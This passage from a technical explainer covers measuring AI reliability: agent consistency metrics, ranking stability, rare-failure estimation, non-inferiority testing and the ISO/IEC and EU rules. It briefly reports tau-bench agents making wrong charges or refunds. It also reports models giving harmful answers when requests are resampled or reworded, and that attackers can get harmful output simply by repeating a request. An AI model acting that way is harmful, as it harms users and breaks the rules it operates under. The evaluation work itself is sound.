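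From these data they calculated twelve metrics in four groups. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Group | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
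| | Resources | exp(−average of standard deviation / mean), for cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompts (three metrics) | min(accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1) |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
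| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that have one |

The consistency score is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, so the two action metrics together share one third of the weight. The robustness score is the average of its three ratios, and the predictability score is the Brier metric alone. Overall reliability is the average of these three scores.

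### How chance affects the metrics

Outcome consistency should be 0 for a task that an agent solves half the time, like a coin flip, and 1 for a task it always solves or always fails. But five runs cannot split evenly. A split of three to two scores 0.04, four to one scores 0.36, and five to none scores 1. With a fair coin these have probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, so the average score is 0.2. For a true success rate p and K runs, the expected score is

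(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

Testers can remove this bias by replacing the score S with (K × S − 1) / (K − 1), which turns 0.2 into 0. Agent B would average 0.23 before the correction and 0.04 after it.

Capping the robustness ratios at 1 makes inconsistent agents look less robust, even when a change does no harm. An agent will do slightly better in some tests and slightly worse in others under a change that has no effect. The cap removes only the gains, so random variation lowers the average ratio. Suppose agent B attempts the 26 airline tasks once under normal conditions and once with harmless paraphrases. Its capped ratio will average about 0.92, or about 0.96 with five attempts at each task in both conditions. Agent A would score exactly 1. An uncapped difference with a paired confidence interval would avoid this problem.

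### What the Princeton study found

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. The agents used similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of time and money also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that larger models have more ways to approach a task, but a weak model can also get a high consistency score by failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that such repeated failure explains why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

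Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changes of format, but their scores for paraphrases varied much more. The researchers call this counterintuitive, because agents seemed to handle real technical failures better than a change of wording. However, the fault test was milder than its stated 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. An agent would see a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of its calls, so a high score is weak evidence that it can handle failures.

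Another weakness is that the published protocol removes very short paraphrases but describes no check that the meaning is unchanged. In one of its examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, it was still low. For most models, keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence would have worked no better than selecting answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

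Wrong answer keys can distort these results by making an agent that is rightly confident look overconfident. When the researchers compared the 26 verified tasks with the original 50, almost every agent had better predictability and safety on the verified tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability improved only a little in 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The gain in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Low outcome consistency supports this conclusion, but the overall reliability score may exaggerate the contrast. It has less room to rise than accuracy because two of the three robustness ratios were already near their maximum, and an agent that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark.

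### Why safety is kept out of the average

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench than earlier ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters, such as when an agent behaves safely 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They want any decline in safety treated as a hard constraint.

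The numbers support them. Their combined safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

If the maximum severity is 1, the agent in the example scores 0.99 for safety. If its other three scores averaged 0.80, adding safety as a fourth would raise the overall score to 0.85. Reporting the safety score separately would still hide the disaster, because that score is also an average. A count of violations at each level of severity would be more useful.

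The harm metric is also lenient. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10 on a scale that described 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the metric treats ratings of 6 to 8 as medium and gives them half the maximum weight.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made a similar argument about language models. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

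The formula for outcome consistency shows where each side is right. For an agent with average accuracy A, the true value of the metric cannot be lower than (2A − 1)²:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 98% | 0.92 |

At 60% accuracy, consistency can take almost any value, so it has to be measured separately. At 98%, measuring it adds little information, although the remaining failures may still be serious. The table also shows that the metrics are less independent of raw accuracy than the researchers state.

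A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. For example, people who use an agent to brainstorm want different ideas each time. To account for this, users can leave metrics out.

### How stable agent rankings are

Noise between runs matters most when people compare agents with similar scores. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the US standards institute to make repeated runs a basic requirement of evaluation instead of an optional setting. To detect a true difference d between two agents with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, testers need about

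n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With the median of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, a difference of two points requires nine runs per agent and a difference of one point requires 36. These numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks, not to new ones.

Rankings of agents can be fairly stable if their scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times on tasks that involve making programs faster. The same agents came first, second and last each time, and only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order between any two runs. All the changes were between agents with similar scores.

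A model's average score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent's quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100 over five runs. But of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others.

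Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that rankings also vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. Task length can matter a great deal. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about one point apart on short tasks, but Llama was 20 points ahead on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far rankings depend on the scaffold. They divided the variation in agents' results into parts and calculated the reliability of a ranking of models as

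M / [M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s)]

M is the variance between models. T measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. A value of 1 means the ranking contains no noise.

Adding tasks reduces T/t and the last term but leaves S/s unchanged. If M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, regardless of the number of tasks. On nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking model-scaffold combinations, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44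 to 0.75.

The estimates for scaffolds are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, the estimated correlation between the rankings under two scaffolds was 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). The data also contained too few repeated runs to separate noise between runs from the effects of particular combinations of task, model and scaffold.

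Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, which adds its own errors. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) found that individual judges' scores were almost impossible to reproduce (correlation 0.003), while the average of a panel of 32 judges differed by only 0.03 between two runs. Averaging cancels random errors but not a bias that all the judges share. A judge's errors can also differ between the agents being compared. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge on τ-bench confidently preferred the worse of two agents. Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on an earlier agent could make them less accurate, so testers need to check the judge against human labels for each new agent.

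## Estimating the probability of rare failures

An agent that completes every task in a test may still fail occasionally in use. If it fails once in 10,000 requests, a test of 2,000 cases would probably contain no failures, but a million requests a day would produce about 100. If a test finds no failures, testers can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. To measure very low rates, they need methods that use near misses.

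### The rule of three

Suppose the X-ray classifier returned a result for all 2,000 images, and the testers want to know how often it might return none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 2,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows for one failure.

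Measuring a low failure rate takes far more trials than putting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about ten million trials.

The rule assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same prompt, like clustered test items, may not be independent. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, 300 prompts run 100 times each count as only 300 trials, and the limit is 1 in 100.

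The trials also have to represent normal use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a test suite designed to trigger failures does not necessarily show how often they occur in operation. Finally, testers have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about medical side effects, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for events whenever it reports none. If a checker misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

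OpenAI researchers tried to obtain a representative sample before releasing a model by having it write the next reply in conversations that users had had with an earlier model (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 replies without that misbehaviour.

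Williams and colleagues' forecasts for known kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One forecast was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to a change in what users asked. Accurate forecasts therefore require simulated tools that behave like the real ones, as well as realistic inputs.

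### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling spends most of its trials on inputs that the model handles easily. Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 for simulating particles, concentrates on inputs that come close to failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their method has these steps:

1. Choose a distribution of inputs, such as an image with random noise, and a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure and reaches zero when it fails. For a classifier, this can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right one.
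2. Draw N inputs at random, and set the first level so that the top 10% of scores reach it.
3. Keep those inputs and copy them at random until there are N again. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
4. Set the next level at the top 10% of the new scores, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply the shares of inputs that reached each level.

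With suitable steps, the inputs after step 3 are approximately a random sample of the original distribution, restricted to those above the level. For three levels L₁, L₂ and 0, the failure probability is

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ 0, given score ≥ L₂)

For example, suppose the X-ray classifier gives a diseased image a score of 0.9, and testers want to know how often random noise would push that score below the decision threshold of 0.5:

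| Stage | Noisy copies | Disease score to reach | Copies that reach it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.80 or lower | 100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.65 or lower | 100 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Below 0.50 | 20 | 0.02 |

The estimate is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A plain test with 3,000 noisy copies would have a 55% chance of finding no failures.

Splitting takes more than 3,000 runs, however, because the model has to run again after every small step. With many steps per copy, it may need no fewer runs than plain sampling when the failure rate is 1 in 5,000. Its advantage grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds one stage to splitting but multiplies the runs needed for plain sampling by ten.

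If no input can cause a failure, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a result of zero does not prove that failures are impossible.

Splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, had already established that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 properties. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the 172. Splitting found a violation of every one, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328.

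*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tests whether the failure probability is below a critical value. The method replaces only the lowest-scoring input at each step, and needs as few as two inputs at a time. With two inputs and a 1% risk of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability equals the critical value, the test takes at most 64 replacements for a critical value of 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for 10⁻³⁰. Each replacement requires several dozen runs of the network. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) aims to reduce the computation further by using the network's gradients, which indicate how each part of the input affects the output.

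*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often language models write far too much. The score was the length of the response, and failure meant at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each reached by a tenth of the responses at that stage. At the last stage, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of failure, based on 3,700 responses in total, was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

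The prompts were random strings of 40 tokens, chosen with the help of a second, usually smaller, model, so these estimates are not predictions of how often users would see such responses. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers compared splitting with plain sampling in four cases, and in each the average splitting estimate lay within plain sampling's 95% interval. They did not validate estimates of much lower probabilities.

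### Sampling more of the likely failures

Importance sampling also makes failures more common in the test. Testers draw inputs from a distribution Q that contains more failures than the normal distribution P, then weight each failure to undo the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the model fails on input xᵢ and 0 otherwise. If a type of question makes up 1% of normal use and 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as 0.02.

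Kim and colleagues used this method on school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 variants of each. Failures were concentrated on a few details. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A program learned which details caused failures and tested them more often. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, but only 3.7 in one case. On another problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

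The measured failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the study does not yet demonstrate the "five-nines" reliability (99.999%) in its title. The researchers also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures, because the program can only learn from failures it has already found.

A language model can also give a harmful answer to a request that it usually answers safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

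One method for estimating these probabilities alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweights the results. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

The estimated probability of failure for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the probability for other wordings. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%.

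### Extrapolating to more queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each query in a small set produces a given behaviour, called the query's elicitation probability. It then uses these measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

The method transforms each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In an invented example, 1% of 1,000 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the highest is 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor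 for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

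Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term, and the forecasts were still accurate. All the forecasts rely on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't hold if attackers adapt. Angell and colleagues also successfully predicted the worst case on unseen queries, but they split reworded requests at random, so many of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of requests in the test set.

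### Average performance, failure probability and the worst case

Claims about robustness to noise can refer to three different quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | How testers assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | The mean score on inputs with random noise | A noisy copy of the test set |
| Probability of failure | How often a stated failure occurs under a stated distribution of inputs | Plain sampling, splitting or importance sampling |
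| Worst case | Whether any allowed input causes a failure | Adversarial testing or formal proof |

If every wrong answer counts as a failure, average accuracy is 1 minus the average probability of failure. But failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million both give an accuracy that rounds to 100.0%, and average accuracy can be this high even if the model fails half the time on one image.

A model with excellent average performance and a tiny probability of failure can still fail badly in the worst case. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one brightness level moves the total up or down by 1. An image's total is 1,000 from the decision threshold. If noise moves every pixel one level up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. Crossing the threshold would take a change of ten standard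 deviations, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²¹, so testing with random noise could not feasibly find a failure. But someone who knows the classifier can choose the direction of each change so that none cancel, and can then cross the threshold by changing just over 1,000 pixels by one level.

Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the model fail, often by following the network's gradients. A successful attack proves that a failing input exists, but an unsuccessful one does not prove that there are none. Formal methods can prove that no failing input exists within a stated range. Exact proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and faster approximate methods fail to certify some robust networks. ISO/IEC note that statistical methods cannot give such guarantees, although they can find counterexamples.

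Tit and colleagues compared their test with a formal verifier on 225 cases from a collision avoidance system for drones. Their test passed all 107 cases that the verifier certified, but also nine that the verifier did not certify, even with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. They conclude that this value was still too high. Alternatively, the sampling may never have reached the failing inputs. The test's guarantee assumes that each new input is independent of the others, and a limited number of small steps achieves this only approximately.

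When each pixel in images of handwritten digits could change by up to 0.1, an approximate formal method proved 22% of the images robust, while the statistical test passed 85%. The share of images with no failing input should lie between these two figures.

Whether to measure a model's probability of failure or its worst-case performance depends on the source of the changes to its inputs. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that worst-case measures are often unsuitable when changes occur by chance. For scanner noise, the probability of failure is the natural measure. A low probability of failure under random noise offers little reassurance if someone is deliberately trying to make the model fail.

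If a language model's outputs are random, an attacker may be able to get a harmful answer by repeating a request, without a clever prompt. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one.

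## Setting thresholds and demonstrating robustness

Blurring the 2,000 X-ray images lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 91%. To decide whether the classifier is robust to blur, testers need a margin (the largest performance drop they will accept) and enough images to show that the true drop is smaller. They have to set both before they see the results; otherwise they could pick a margin that the classifier happens to meet.

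### The order of the work

A test that has to convince other people can follow these steps:

1. State the domain of use and the changes to expect in it, such as portable scanners and slight movement blur.
2. Choose the metrics and the subgroups.
3. Fix a margin or a minimum score for each check, and write down the reasons.
4. Calculate how many cases each check needs, including the check on the smallest subgroup.
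5. Set aside final test data that nobody uses for training, tuning or choosing between models.
6. Run every planned check on the version of the model that users will get, and keep the result for each case.
7. Report all the planned checks, including the ones the model failed, and label anything found later as exploratory.
8. Test again after any change to the model, its software or its conditions of use.

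### Choosing a margin

A margin has to be justified by how people will use the model. For the X-ray classifier, a margin of 3.5 percentage points means accepting up to 35 more errors per 1,000 blurred images than the 60 it makes per 1,000 sharp ones. If a tenth of a hospital's images are blurred, that adds at most 3.5 errors per 1,000 images overall, but all of these extra errors affect patients who could not keep still.

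A margin for accuracy limits how many more errors a classifier can make, but not which kind. In the blur test, the classifier labelled 60 fewer images correctly. If all 60 extra errors were missed cases of disease, sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 75%, because only 400 of the images show the disease. Testers who care about missed disease therefore need a separate margin for sensitivity.

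Testers can usefully compare the model's drop in performance on blurred images with radiologists' drop on the same images, and its performance with that of whatever the hospital uses now. They also need to set a minimum score, because a model that performs poorly even on sharp images can still stay within any permitted drop.

### Requirements in the ISO/IEC draft

The draft standard DIS 24029-3, which ISO/IEC have yet to publish in final form, turns many of these steps into formal duties.

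Under the draft, developers have to specify robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project, and set thresholds that they justify in the documentation. If they don't set a threshold then, they have to set one during development, taking the model's baseline performance into account. ISO/IEC want thresholds to reflect the task, the domain, the context of use, existing knowledge and good practice, but give no numbers. Setting a threshold later is practical because developers may not know at the start what is achievable. But if they base it only on the model's existing performance, a model that was never good enough can meet it by not getting worse.

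The draft has a decision rule for each of three measures:

| Measure | The system counts as robust if |
|---|---|
| Performance drop between normal and changed conditions | The measured drop is below the threshold |
| Failure rate in a test aimed at one kind of change | The measured rate is below the threshold |
| Probability that the system violates a robustness property | The probability is below a critical value |

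There is no such rule for two other methods, which estimate how far an input is from a point where the output changes or how curved the network's output space is. ISO/IEC recommend them only for comparing models.

The draft distinguishes three designs for the test data: a representative data set that testers transform, a set of matched pairs, and two separate sets for normal and abnormal conditions. The blur test uses matched pairs, and the comparison with a new hospital uses two separate sets. With two sets, the main difference has to be the condition under test, which is hard to achieve when patients, scanners and labelling all differ. In every design, the normal data have to represent the intended domain of use. The content of the test data should also be independent of the training data as far as practical, which would exclude a second X-ray of a patient whose first one was in the training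 set.

The documentation has to cover the following points:

- the intended domain of use and its relevant attributes
- whether the test concerns robustness inside that domain or outside it, and which unusual conditions it covers
- the expected response to each change, where the method needs one
- the risks to robustness that the developers identified
- the thresholds and the reasons for them
- how the testers selected, generated or transformed the data, including any software they used

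Robustness testing continues after release. Moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision, so ISO/IEC recommend checking that it still meets its thresholds. Operators have to collect representative data regularly and test whether the system meets the original thresholds on that data, more often where the risk is higher. If a system keeps learning in use, they have to assess each update on both the new and the previous data distributions.

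Small losses can still accumulate if testers compare each update only with the one before. Five updates that each lose one point would each stay within a margin of 3.5 points, although together they lose five. Testers can avoid this by comparing every update with the version that first passed.

### The measured drop and the true drop

The draft's rule for performance drops compares the measured drop directly with the threshold, without allowing for sampling error. With a threshold of 3.5 points, the X-ray classifier would count as robust to blur because its measured drop was 3.0 points, but a different sample of 2,000 images could easily have given a drop of 3.6 points.

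A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, takes account of this. It starts from the assumption that the true drop is at least as large as the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data are clear enough. In a large test, the model passes if

measured drop + 1.645 × SE < margin

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The blur test had a standard error of 0.59 points, so the upper limit is 3.0 + 1.645 × 0.59, or about 4.0 points, and the classifier fails. The test was too small to show whether the true drop is above 3.5 points.

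The two rules give very different chances of passing. The table assumes 2,000 images and a flip rate of 7%, as in the blur test, and uses the normal approximation:

| True drop | Chance that the measured drop is below 3.5 points | Chance that the upper limit is below 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 99% | 82% |
| 3 points | 80% | 21% |
| 3.5 points | 50% | 5% |
| 4 points | 20% | Under 1% |

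A classifier whose true drop is exactly at the margin would pass the draft's rule half the time, however large the test. If the true drop is above the margin, a smaller test makes a wrong pass more likely. With a true drop of 5 points, the chance of passing is below 1% with 2,000 images but a little under 20% with 200. A developer with a weak model would therefore have a better chance of passing with fewer images. Under the non-inferiority rule, a small test makes passing harder, so the developer has a reason to collect more data.

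The rule for failure rates also doesn't account for sampling uncertainty. A system with no failures in 100 trials has a measured failure rate of 0%, which is below a 1% threshold, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 3%.

ISO/IEC could account for statistical uncertainty by applying the threshold to the upper confidence limit of the performance drop instead of the measured drop. Testers can already do this without breaking the draft's rule, because if the upper limit is below the threshold, the measured drop is too.

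### How many images the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of passing a model that deserves to pass. For a paired test with 80% power and a one-sided 95% limit, the number of images is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (f − d²) / (m − d)²

where m is the margin, d the expected drop and f the flip rate, all as fractions. (If an output can change from one wrong answer to another, f should count only changes between right and wrong.) With a margin of 3.5 points, an expected drop of 3 and a flip rate of 7%, this gives

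n = 6.18 × (0.07 − 0.0009) / 0.005² ≈ 17,000

The result depends above all on the distance between the expected drop and the margin:

| Margin | Images needed if the true drop is 3 points | Images needed if it is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 17,100 | 1,900 |
| 4 points | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 480 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of images needed. The 2,000 images would have been about enough for a classifier that loses two points under blur, but too few for one that loses three.

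Testers can estimate the expected drop and the flip rate in a pilot, using data kept out of the final test. Blurring each of the 2,000 images nine times would not replace 17,000 different images, because the model's results on copies of the same image tend to be correlated. If the hospital cannot supply enough images, the developers can try to make the model less sensitive to blur, or the testers can report that the result is inconclusive. Widening the margin is legitimate only if the reasons for the original margin were wrong.

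Each subgroup needs its own sample size calculation. If the testers require at least 90% accuracy on portable images and expect 95%, they need about 180 portable images for 80% power. A random test set with 5% portable images would need 3,600 images to include that many, so it is more efficient to collect extra portable images and weight the groups when calculating overall accuracy.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

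Finding no significant change in performance does not show that a model is robust, although some evaluators conclude that it does. Suppose the testers had blurred only 200 X-ray images, and the classifier lost ten correct answers and gained four. The drop would again be 3 points, but with so few changed results, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.18, which is not significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 6.6.

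The result is compatible with no effect and with an effect almost twice the margin. With too little data, an ordinary significance test fails to reject its null hypothesis that there is no drop. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the drop is unacceptable, and failing to reject that is the safer error when people will rely on the model.

The opposite mistake is to reject a model because its drop is significant. In a large enough test, almost any drop is significant, even one too small to matter. With all 2,000 images, the classifier's drop is highly significant, but it would pass if the margin were 5 points, because the upper limit of the drop is 4.0.

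### Repeated use of the test set

The confidence limits are valid only if the test images had no influence on the model. Developers break this condition when they look at the score, change the model and test it again on the same images.

Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 94%. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would score about 95.0% on the 2,000 test images, and the best of 100 such versions would score about 95.3%. This inflation is larger on small groups of images. If 20 versions had a true accuracy of 70% on portable images, the best would score about 78% on the 100 portable images in the test set. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the inflation.

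Test scores can become more misleading if developers use each result to guide the next change, even if they never see the images. In an extreme case, a program could generate 100 sets of random answers for the 2,000 X-ray images and receive only the score of each set. It then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote for each image. The vote would be right on about 57% of the test images, but on only 50% of new ones.

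Reusing a test set does not always spoil comparisons between models. Researchers had reused the ImageNet test photographs for years, yet Taori and colleagues found that scores on them still predicted scores on ImageNetV2. Reuse is a bigger problem for thresholds than for rankings, because inflating every score equally leaves the models' order unchanged but can push a model above a fixed minimum.

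Repeated attempts also weaken a non-inferiority test. A model with a true drop exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Developers can limit the problem by using the tuning data for everyday decisions, recording every use of the final test set, and collecting new images after a failed test. They can also let another organisation hold the images and report only whether the model passed. Adel and colleagues list independence and support for regulatory compliance among the benefits of third-party testing, and data privacy among its risks. A pass or fail result reveals less than a score, but developers can still exploit it through repeated attempts.

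### Many criteria that must all pass

Testers who search many subgroups for a significant gap have to correct for multiple comparisons, but they don't need to if the model must pass every check before release. They would approve an unacceptable model only if it passed every check, including the one where its true performance is unacceptable. The probability of passing that check is at most 5%, and adding other checks can only lower the chance of approval.

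Requiring a model to pass every check makes good models more likely to fail. With ten independent checks at 80% power each, a model that should pass all of them has only a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of doing so. For an 80% chance overall, each check needs a power of about 98%, which takes roughly 2.2 times as many images. It is therefore worth deciding before the test which checks are conditions for release and which are only for information. A correction for multiple testing would be necessary if passing any one of several checks were enough for a claim, because each additional check would be another chance to pass by luck.

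Small subgroups need a separate rule. Using exact binomial probabilities, testers need at least 29 images to show 90% accuracy, even if the model gets every one right, because a model with 90% accuracy has a 5.2% chance of a perfect score on 28. The testers can collect more images of such a group, pool it with similar groups if they planned this in advance, or state that the evidence does not cover it. Recording the group as passed because the model made no errors would repeat the mistake of treating a non-significant drop as evidence of robustness.

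### Laws and official guidance

In the EU, the AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The article sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare performance drops. It treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of cybersecurity.

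Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, and also requires organisational measures. ISO/IEC similarly accept a system that detects an unusual condition and hands control to a person. For example, a hospital could send every portable image to a radiologist. The testers would then have to measure both how reliably the software recognises portable images and how well the classifier performs on the rest.

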